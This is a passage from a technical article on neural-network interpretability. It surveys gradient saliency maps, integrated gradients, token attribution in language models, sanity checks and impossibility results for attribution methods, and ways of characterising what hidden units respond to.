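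| Mean absolute, root-mean-square or maximum slope | 1 | typical or largest steepness |
| Garson | 50% | share of the absolute weights |
| Olden | −1 | the slope if every hidden unit were active |
| First-order Sobol index | 0.1 | share of variance from x1 alone |
| Total Sobol index | 0.9 | share of variance that involves x1 in any way |

All of these values are calculated correctly, but only the two Sobol indices together show that x1 affects the output mostly in combination with x2.

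### Explaining one picture

An average over a dataset cannot explain why a classifier called one particular photograph a dog. For that, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, went back to the slope at a single point. If a class score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network's score S is not a weighted sum, but close to a given image I0 it is nearly one:

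S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I0

So they computed w with one backward pass, took its largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and displayed the result as an image called a saliency map. The map shows where a small change to a pixel would alter the score most, but not whether making the pixel brighter would raise or lower the score.

Simonyan and colleagues had trained the network on image labels alone, without object locations. To check whether the saliency maps contained that information, they treated the pixels in the top 5% of saliency as samples of the object and those in the bottom 30% as samples of the background. They used colour to fill in the rest of the object, then drew a box around it. This method had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 competition for locating objects. The winner had an error rate of 29.9%, and the group's entry from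 the year before had 50.0%, though both had been trained on marked locations.

Covering part of an image measures the total effect of hiding that part instead of a slope. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, they also recorded the most active group of hidden units in a late layer. This group responded to lettering on the car, although the classification depended most on the wheel. What a hidden unit responds to may therefore not show how it affects the output, which also made ALVINN's units hard to interpret.

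Bau points out that the grey square is arbitrary, since a blur or a circle would work equally well and might give a different map. The method is also slow, because it needs hundreds of runs for one image.

### Flat spots and integrated gradients

In a linear model, the natural measure of what an input adds to the output is its weight multiplied by its value, the same product that Gorman and Sejnowski used for sonar echoes. The counterpart for a deep network is gradient times input, or, if the baseline isn't zero,

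(xi − x′i) · ∂F/∂xi

where x′ is the baseline and the derivative is taken at x. This estimates the total effect of moving from x′ to x by assuming that the slope at x holds the whole way.

Often it doesn't. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. Suppose the input is x = 2 and the baseline is 0. The output has risen from 0 to 1, and only x has changed, so x must be responsible for the whole increase. But the function has saturated by x = 2, so its gradient there is 0, and so is gradient times input. The same can happen with an image classifier that already assigns one class a probability near 1, because a small change to any one pixel then has little effect on the output.

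Their solution, integrated gradients, uses the slopes along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

IG(i) = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xi dt

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1. In practice, a computer averages the slopes at a finite number of points. With five evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives an attribution of 0.8. With 25 points, it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5% of the exact value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

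There is an easy way to tell whether the number of points is high enough. Integrated gradients always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, so a mismatch means that the sum is still too coarse. Completeness is one of several conditions, or axioms, that Sundararajan and colleagues use to argue for the method:

- If the input and the baseline differ in one variable and the outputs differ, that variable gets a non-zero attribution. (They call this "sensitivity", in a different sense from a derivative.)
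- A variable that the function doesn't depend on gets zero.
- Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they are built inside.
- The attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of the attributions for each.
- Two interchangeable variables get equal attributions if they have equal values in both the input and the baseline.

The gradient fails the first condition, as the example shows. The third rules out two popular methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, which pass the output score backwards through the network and divide it among the units of each layer. They avoid flat spots by using finite differences in place of derivatives, but the chain rule doesn't hold for finite differences, so the result can depend on how the network is built and not only on the function it computes. This is a defect for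 a user who only wants to know which inputs mattered. But someone studying hidden units can't learn anything about the inside of a network from an attribution that satisfies the third condition, beyond what the network's inputs and outputs already determine.

The argument for using a straight line relies on a theorem about sharing the costs of a joint project. Eric Friedman proved in 2004 that completeness and the second, third and fourth conditions together lead to methods that add up slopes along some path from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues then proved that the straight line is the only single path that treats interchangeable variables equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that later work has derived the same method from other sets of axioms, but that every such proof fixes the class of methods in advance.

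Integrated gradients has competitors if averages over several paths are allowed. The best known is the Shapley value from game theory, which the widely used software method SHAP approximates. To compute it, one switches the variables from baseline to actual value one after another, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages over all possible orders. The two methods can give different answers. For the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients credits the entire output of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller number at every point on the line after the baseline. The Shapley value gives each variable 1/2, because the output rises only at the second switch, and each variable comes second in one of the two orders. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Computation time is a firmer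 reason to choose integrated gradients, since an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! possible orders, and even one order takes 10,000 runs.

The choice of baseline often matters more than any of this. In the toy network at (1, 1), the output is 0. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 0 to both inputs, because each one's slope is 1 on the first half of the line and −1 on the second. With a baseline of (0, 1), x1 gets −1. Both answers are correct, because turning on both inputs leaves the output unchanged, while turning on x1 when x2 is already on lowers it by 1. Covering one input at a time gives −1 for each, which adds up to −2 instead of the total change of 0.

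Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the baseline for images, and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text. They also want the output at the baseline to be close to zero, so that the attributions account for nearly the whole score.

When the method was applied to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer required, "how many" got high attribution for numerical answers, as it should, but the name "charles" got high attribution for yes-or-no answers. In a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they had different neighbours. This led to the discovery that a design flaw kept the network from combining information about atoms with information about the bonds between them. The second case is more impressive because people could confirm the flaw without trusting the attributions.

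### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can make a word 1% larger. Researchers therefore take derivatives with respect to the numbers in each token's embedding, the vector with which the model starts. Each token then has hundreds or thousands of slopes, which have to become one score. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products, which gives a score with a sign. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use the length of the gradient vector instead:

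influence of token t = ‖∂L/∂xt‖

This is proportional to the largest change in L that a small, fixed-size change to the token's vector could cause. L can be the score of one possible next token. In one sentence, the small model LLaMA-3.2 1B predicted the word "liberal" mainly because of "Columbia", and "conservative" mainly because of "the South". L can also measure how confident the model is, or how its whole set of predictions shifts, which is useful in translation, where many next words would be acceptable.

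Liu and colleagues tested the scores on six models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. On LLaMA-3.2 1B, in a test that requires predicting the last word of a passage, removing random tokens gave a combined score of −0.26. Integrated gradients gave −1.19, gradient times input −1.28, and the two best new variants −1.32. Over two tasks and six models, the new variants did significantly better in 10 of 12 comparisons, and integrated gradients did better in one, on the largest model. The improvement over older gradient methods is mostly small, but all the gradient methods do much better than random choice. The computation is fast. In one example on an ordinary workstation graphics card, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027.

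For text, a second prompt is often a better baseline than zeros. For the prompt "The capital of France is", a researcher can use "The capital of Italy is" as the baseline and the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome" as the output, so that the attributions reflect the choice of country rather than the grammar of the sentence. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) apply gradient times input and integrated gradients to pairs of prompts in this way, mostly to trace components inside the model. They note that swapping in a value from the other prompt and rerunning the model measures a real effect but requires a separate run for each component, while one backward pass covers all components but gives an approximation that may miss important effects.

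Measuring how much each input matters is harder for long answers, because a model writes one token at a time and each new token becomes an input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between explaining a token by everything before it, explaining it by the prompt alone with the text generated so far held fixed, and explaining a whole passage by the prompt. Confusing these leads to mistakes. For example, if a model has just written "New", that word may have the most influence on "York", but this doesn't help someone who wants to know what in the prompt led to "New York".

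To explain a whole passage, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens and attributes the sum to the inputs, which takes computation roughly proportional to the number of tokens. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) instead averages the attributions from each step, using AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, and discards any attribution to generated tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) argues against counting only the prompt's direct influence, because much of the prompt's influence passes through the model's own intermediate text. For example, if a number in the prompt has a direct influence of 0.1 on the final answer, and also accounts for 0.5 of a line of working that accounts for 0.8 of the answer, its full influence is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. FlashTrace,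 described in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), follows such indirect routes for a limited number of steps.

*DeltaTrace* (2026) also uses a baseline, the prompt with the chosen part masked. It measures how much less probable the model's stored response becomes and divides the difference among the masked tokens. Like integrated gradients, these shares can be positive or negative and add up to the total difference. Because both runs score the same response, the shares apply only to the probability of that text. They don't show what the model would have written without those tokens, which could be different reasoning that ends in the same answer.

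All of these methods need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an interface don't provide. Covering parts of the prompt still works on these models, but each test requires another paid query. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead trains a separate, smaller model on observed prompts and responses to score how well a prompt sentence fits a response sentence. The highest-scoring prompt sentences serve as the explanation. The paper rejects asking the language model which sentences it used, since the answer would come from the same process that the researcher is trying to check. However, the scores describe the original model only as far as the smaller model has learned to imitate it, and two sentences can fit together well without one having caused the other.

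## When does a sensitivity measure give the wrong answer?

Every method described so far returns a score for each input, whatever the network or question, and the scores alone don't show whether they describe the network correctly. A simple edge detector can pick out the dog in a picture of a dog without access to any network, so a saliency map's picking out the dog does not show that the map describes the network correctly. Researchers often judged saliency maps by eye and trusted them on this basis.

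### Maps that survive the loss of the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputed the saliency maps at each stage. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change a great deal. They ran the test on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

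The plain gradient passed the test, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the activations of a late layer, weighted by their average gradients. Guided Backprop failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers had random weights. It sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, which gives crisp and attractive pictures.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the shape of a bird was still visible in the attribution map after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized. The ranking of pixels by absolute attribution also stayed similar, but when signs were included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so even random gradients produce a noisy copy of the picture.

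Edges can also appear for a simpler reason. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network that applies one small pattern of weights at every position in an image, passes each result through a ReLU and sums the outputs. A pixel's gradient then depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. In an even patch of sky, the ReLUs are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, their states differ, so the edge shows up in the map whether or not it matters for classification.

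In the experiment, scrambling the top layers changed the plain gradient, so Bau's summary that gradient-based maps barely change is too broad.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the result depends on the task. A digit image contains nothing but the digit, so a map that highlights the digit may be correct for both the trained network and the random one. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backprop gave different maps for trained and random networks, and it highlighted the espresso when it determined the label. Their evidence is mostly example maps judged by eye, a practice the original test was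 meant to replace, but the examples show that Guided Backprop can respond to training.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the scoring and to the order of randomisation. A common measure of similarity between two maps depends on how their pixels vary together. Random noise has no such covariance, so a method that returned only noise would get nearly the best possible score. The gradients of deep ReLU networks are noisy, so they score better than they should.

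Randomising from the top layer down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a correct map should leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one activation is ten times another and both get random weights from the same normal distribution centred on zero. If the larger one raises the next unit's sum, the smaller one has only about a 3% chance of raising it more. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising a layer may hardly alter the output. Binder and colleagues found a case in ResNet-34 where the class scores before and after randomisation were strongly correlated, so it was correct for the map to stay the same.

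They also blurred the highest-scoring regions, measured the fall in the network's output, and found that Guided Backprop and several variants of LRP beat the gradient methods on this test. They concluded that weight randomisation should be used to pass or fail methods, not to rank them, which seems right. But their argument about intact lower layers doesn't cover the last stage of the original test, when no trained layer was left and Guided Backprop still produced nearly the same picture.

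### Gradients that change while every prediction stays the same

The plain gradient has a different weakness. A classifier computes a raw score f(i) for each class i and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(i) = exp(f(i)) / Σj exp(f(j))

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function of the input, g(x), to every score. The new probabilities are

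exp(f(i) + g) / Σj exp(f(j) + g) = exp(g)·exp(f(i)) / (exp(g)·Σj exp(f(j))) = p(i)

so the factor exp(g) cancels and no prediction changes for any input. The gradient of the score does change:

∇(f(i) + g) = ∇f(i) + ∇g

Adding the same smooth function of the inputs to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it can change the gradient of a score to any value. For example, suppose the score for "dog" is 3·x1 and the score for "cat" is x1, so the second input, x2, has no effect. Adding 100·x2 to both scores leaves the probabilities dependent only on x1, but the gradient of the dog score becomes (3, 100), which makes x2 look far more important than x1.

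There is a partial remedy, which is to differentiate the logarithm of the probability:

∇ log p(i) = ∇f(i) − Σj p(j)·∇f(j)

Adding g contributes ∇g to the first term and subtracts Σj p(j)·∇g from it, and these cancel because the probabilities sum to 1. g also cancels in a difference between two scores. In a language model, for example, g changes the raw score of a single token but not the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", which Arora and colleagues used with pairs of prompts.

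The remedy is partial because a function's slope can change a lot while its value barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, fast wave, ε·sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 100,000, the wave changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 100. They also note that when a network is very confident, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so a little noise can outweigh them.

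These constructions show only what is possible, and training may not produce anything like them. The gradients of real classifiers usually do highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that this happens because exp(f(i)) acts as a rough model of what images of class i look like. The gradient would then point towards a more typical image of the class, whether or not the classifier uses the details that make an image typical when it tells classes apart.

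To test this, they trained image classifiers with an extra term in the loss that moved the implied model closer to the real images or further from them. Closer models had clearer gradients, which were also better than an ordinary network's own gradients at finding the pixels that network could do without. This is a problem for anyone who treats a saliency map as a description of one particular network, since the better map came from a different one. The extra term also reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. They advise avoiding gradients of raw scores where possible.

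### Removing the highlighted pixels

An obvious check is to delete the pixels with the highest attributions and see whether accuracy falls. But the network was not trained on images with missing pixels, so accuracy may fall because the altered images are unlike the training data, not because the deleted pixels contained important information.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 classifier scored 76.68% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way scored 63.53%. The damaged pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

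Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image and trains a new network on the altered images. If the top-ranked pixels are the informative ones, the new network should do badly. They first tried the idea on artificial data in which only four of the 16 inputs were informative, and ranked the inputs in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs had been removed and only the four informative ones remained.

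On three large collections of photographs, the gradient, Guided Backprop and integrated gradients all did worse than deleting pixels at random. SmoothGrad, a popular method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Two variants did far better than random deletion. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

The first three methods may still be useful, because the benchmark tests a retrained network, which can learn to use pixels that the original ignored. If either the ears or the tail is enough to identify a dog, a map that correctly shows the original network relying on the ears will score badly, because the new network will use the tail. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the network and that features can be redundant, and they measure accuracy at several levels of deletion to detect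 redundancy. Even so, the benchmark measures where the information is in the images, which is not quite the same as what one network uses.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, using an example where the label equals the first of two coin flips. A rule that always deletes the first flip gets the best possible score, whatever network it is supposed to explain. They then ran a similar test on real images, blurring the attribution maps before using them. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

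The reason appears to be that deleting a solid shape destroys more of a picture than deleting scattered pixels. On a set of bird photographs, deleting a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71.0% accuracy, while deleting one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28.2%. This may also partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects.

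### A block that should have been dark

Adding an irrelevant region to the image avoids most of this uncertainty, because the researcher knows which part the network can use. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built images from two blocks, one above the other. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other held the same square pattern in every image. The digit was on top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

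The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the square pattern left nearly every prediction unchanged. Their gradients still highlighted both the digit and the square pattern. In new networks trained with the digit always on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

In what Shah and colleagues call feature leakage, the map for one image also shows where the useful features would be in other images. They proved that this can happen in a simplified setting, a network with one very wide hidden layer. The network's gradient is the same size in every block where the digit could appear and zero in blocks that never contain one.

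Whether this counts as an error depends on what the user wanted to know. The gradient may well be a correct slope, since the network has to process both positions and adding a stroke of a digit to the square pattern could change its score. But the fact that the output would respond to a change in the block doesn't show that the network used what is already there. In this case the user wanted to know the total effect of the block's present contents, which blanking the block measures.

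The maps improved after adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images altered slightly to fool it. These networks' gradients highlighted the digit and left the square dark. The gradients also did better on real photographs, which Shah and colleagues tested with a version of remove-and-retrain that compares the highest-ranked pixels with the lowest-ranked ones. For ordinary networks on two of the four datasets, the pixels with the *smallest* gradients were more informative than those with the largest when fewer than 40% of pixels were kept. This comparison has the weaknesses of retraining, so the planted blocks are better evidence.

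### Baselines and inputs that move together

The choice of baseline can make a sensitivity measure miss an input entirely. If integrated gradients uses a black baseline, the black pixels in an image of a penguin get an attribution of exactly zero, however much the classifier depends on them.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, compared two common baselines for tabular data, each feature's average and its minimum. The choice made a clear difference, and the average was generally worse. They see no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

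Sensitivity measures can also mislead when inputs are correlated. Suppose a table records the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Changing one column alone, as shuffling does, creates impossible pairs such as 30 °C and 50 °F. The network was not trained on such pairs, so the measured effect may have little to do with its behaviour on real data.

Even with perfect measurements, two equally accurate networks can have different sensitivity rankings. One might use only the Celsius column and the other only the Fahrenheit column. A ranking that is faithful to each network then puts a different column first for each, so it isn't stable across equally good networks. A complete ranking can't avoid this by calling the columns tied, because it has to put one above the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are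 correlated in this way, and the proof has been checked in the computer language Lean. For someone studying one particular network, stability is the property to give up, because a ranking that changes after retraining may have been right both times. Such a ranking isn't enough for someone who wants to learn about the weather.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features and proposes scoring features in groups. As a group, the temperature features would then get the same score in both networks.

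Tests on language models can have the same problems. Liu and colleagues' 2026 test replaced tokens with zeros, without retraining the model. It compared the results with those from zeroing random tokens, which controls for the number of gaps but not for how disruptive each gap is. Its results call for caution because the gradient and integrated gradients also seemed to work on photographs until somebody retrained the network. Retraining a language model for every test would be very expensive, and the new model might use the prompt differently. The paired prompts in Arora and colleagues' 2026 work avoid gaps, because replacing "France" with "Italy" leaves an ordinary sentence, but the result applies only to that contrast.

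### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a large class of methods and some common questions, a better formula cannot fix failures like these.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete, in the sense already given for integrated gradients, and linear. Integrated gradients and SHAP are two such methods. A method is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. The question is how the output changes when one feature moves slightly from its present value, for example whether it rises or falls.

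The first assumption is that the feature can vary over an interval around its current value, and that the baseline puts some weight outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models includes ones that combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

A case with one feature shows why the proof works. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0. Between 0.9 and 1.1, model A equals x − 1, which rises, and model B equals 1 − x, which falls. Below 0.9, each model follows a straight line from its value at 0.9 to −5 at x = 0. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is 0 − (−5) = 5 for both models. They get the same attribution even though they behave in opposite ways near the input, and changing their shared output at the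 baseline could make that attribution any other number.

With more features, one can build models that depend on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to the case above. So for any pair of local behaviours there are models that show them and share an attribution. If a test based on the attribution alone has a certain chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is present (its specificity) and of recognising the second (its sensitivity, in the statistical sense), then

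specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip does as well as that.

In a 2021 study of who may join cancer trials, Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an entry rule had no effect on the measured risk of death. By the theorem, a Shapley value of zero doesn't support that conclusion in general.

The guarantee's main limit is that it concerns the worst case. A test fails by this standard if it fails for *some* model in the class, and trained networks might not be among the models that cause failure. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that failures are not confined to rare models. For a family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested how well attribution methods could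 predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. On tabular data the plain gradient sometimes did much better. On images every method was close to chance, though those tests concerned single pixels, which few users of a saliency map care about.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where the attribution gives the slope, or to methods that are not complete and linear, such as the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is fully reliable for detecting an effect if the change is small enough. The theorem is also consistent with completeness, since the attribution of 5 correctly accounts for the difference in output between the input and the baseline.

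Their remedy is to state the question exactly and then run the model on changed inputs until the answer is clear. *Sum-of-Parts* overlooks this remedy when it describes their results as purely negative. If the output can't change faster than some known rate, each random trial has at least a chance c of revealing an effect of a given size, so the chance of missing it in n trials is at most (1 − c)^n. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs find such an effect over 90% of the time and never report one that isn't there. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so the method is impractical for whole images.

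### Questions that a sensitivity measure can answer

A gradient is the right tool when the question is about small changes, such as how much slight camera noise could change a classifier's output. The gradient of a log-probability or of a difference between two scores works best, because a shift common to all the scores cancels out.

For larger changes, running the network on the changed input gives the answer without any approximation, as long as the change could happen. Klimasauskas's credit applicant would get a higher score with 10% more income, and no theorem about attributions undermines that result. Covering parts of an image also lets the user see exactly what changed, which is why Bau considers it one of the most useful of the simple methods.

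Testing every input with direct runs is slow when there are thousands of them, but the gradient can also be used to shortlist inputs for testing, which takes only one backward pass. A bad shortlist wastes some runs and may miss an important input, but it doesn't lead to a false conclusion unless someone treats the inputs left off it as irrelevant.

Suppose a map highlights a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. This doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the watermark, since the gradient also highlighted the square pattern that the digit networks ignored. To test this, the researcher can replace the watermark with ordinary background and run the classifier again, then add the watermark to X-rays from other hospitals and run it on those. If the diagnosis changes with the watermark, the classifier is using it.

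## What makes a hidden unit respond?

Sensitivity measures relate a network's output to its inputs and mostly leave out the hidden units in between. Researchers usually start studying a hidden unit by finding the inputs that activate it most, called its preferred inputs. Neuroscientists do the same with brain cells, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune describe in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). Pomerleau could vary a road's position and orientation, but photographs and sentences can't be described by so few properties. Researchers instead search a large collection of inputs, score a unit's responses to labelled categories, or construct an input from scratch.

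### Collecting the strongest examples

The simplest method is to run a whole dataset through the network, record the unit's activation on every item and look at the items that activate it most. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) made this popular for image classifiers. Annotators looked at the 60 images that activated a unit most and named what the images had in common. If more than 75% of the images fitted the name, the unit counted as a detector. A network trained only to label scenes, such as kitchens and bedrooms, had units that detected objects such as lamps.

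The list can mislead because it shows only the top sentences from one collection. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed several collections of sentences to BERT, an early transformer language model, and recorded the 768 numbers that its last layer produces to represent each sentence. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the sentences with the highest values for number 221 were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they were about dated events, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

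Someone with only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and probably stopped looking for others. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the lists of top sentences, compared with 14% of the lists of random sentences. But each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to geometry. Each collection's sentences occupy their own region of activation space, and nearby sentences tend to have similar meanings. The top sentences in a collection often come from one small neighbourhood at the edge of its region, so they share a topic regardless of what the direction represents. Similarly, people in Italy's northernmost villages mostly speak German, but going north does not in general lead to German speakers. The annotators also saw patterns too readily. One reported 1.6 patterns per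 list, while another reported only 0.56.

Bolukbasi and colleagues call these numbers neurons, but they are coordinates of the residual stream, so the experiment doesn't show that the neurons in MLP layers change their meaning from one dataset to the next. There was little reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful, and random directions in the same space produced patterns just as often. Since a random direction usually has a clear pattern among its top examples, such a pattern is weak evidence that a direction is meaningful. However, for 1.9% of the pairings of a coordinate with a word, the word's frequency changed steadily with the activation in all four datasets, which is far more than chance would produce. Repeating the search on several datasets is an easy way to check whether a pattern holds across them or is specific to one.

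### Below the top of the range

Even with a perfect dataset, the top examples leave out most of what a unit responds to. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this matters. They set each unit of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn and recorded how the accuracy and loss changed on each test image. They then calculated how much of a unit's total effect came from the images that activated it most:

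| Images, ranked by the unit's activation | Average share of its total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

A top-15 image accounts for almost nine times as much of the unit's effect as an average image, so the top images are a sensible place to start. But a description based on 15 images, which one popular method produces, covers only about 0.25% of the unit's total effect. The exact shares are uncertain because the total adds up the size of every change, helpful or harmful, and may include many tiny, meaningless ones.

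A unit can also respond to different things at lower activations than at its highest. One ResNet-50 unit, number 136, was most active on pictures of snowmobiles, skis and sleds, but at lower activations it responded to dog-like animals. Another unit responded to birds across its whole range, but to different kinds at different activation levels. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit with a weighted sum of concepts, which for unit 136 begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

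*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that in networks with ReLUs, low activations commonly matched general concepts such as "building" or "sky", while higher ones matched more specific objects. The low activations often lay in the area around the object that produced the high ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reported that in language models, different concepts occupy different ranges of the same neuron's activation. Suppressing only the range for one concept did less damage to other concepts than suppressing the whole neuron.

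A better procedure is to sample examples from every part of the range, including zero. For a gated neuron in a recent language model, researchers need two lists of extreme examples, because its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that models with billions of parameters have millions of neurons, far too many for people to study closely, so researchers now often have a language model write the descriptions.

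### Scoring selectivity

A selectivity score replaces the list of examples with a number. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) uses the class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

Here μmax is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μrest is its mean activation on everything else. If a unit averages 0.9 on lions and 0.1 on other images, its index is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. A unit equally active on every class scores 0, and a unit active on only one class scores 1.

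The index does not reflect a unit's overall level of activation. Means of 0.009 and 0.001 also give 0.8, although such a unit is barely active on anything. A unit with a little information about every class also gets a low score, as the 2018 paper acknowledges. The formula assumes that activations are never negative. For a gated neuron with means of 0.9 and −0.8, it gives 1.7 / 0.1 = 17, which has no sensible meaning.

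Sim (2016), in *Sensitivity-Characterised Activity Neurogram (SCAN)*, divided the total activation of each unit in a speech recogniser among 40 speech sounds and scored the unit by the entropy of the shares. The entropy is low if one sound accounts for nearly all the activation and highest if all the shares are equal. Silence had by far the largest average share, which Sim took as a sign that many units were devoted to it. But his formula sums activations instead of averaging them, so a common sound gets a larger share even from a unit that is equally active all the time, and Sim mentions that silence was common in the training data.

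How common a category is matters just as much when someone uses a unit as a detector. Suppose a unit fires, meaning that its activation passes some threshold, on 90% of lions and on 2% of everything else. If it has an activation of 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't, its selectivity index is 0.96. Now suppose one image in 1,000 shows a lion. Among 100,000 images there are 100 lions, and the unit fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 2% of the other 99,900 images, which is 1,998. So when it fires, the image shows a lion only

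90 / (90 + 1,998) = 4.3%

of the time. A researcher who calls it a lion unit and reads every activation as "lion" will be wrong 19 times out of 20.

The unit is still useful to the network. It is 45 times as likely to fire for a lion as for anything else, so its firing multiplies the odds of a lion by 45. If a second unit has the same hit rates and makes its mistakes independently, the probability of a lion when both fire is about 67%. A later layer can combine several units in this way, even though none is reliable alone.

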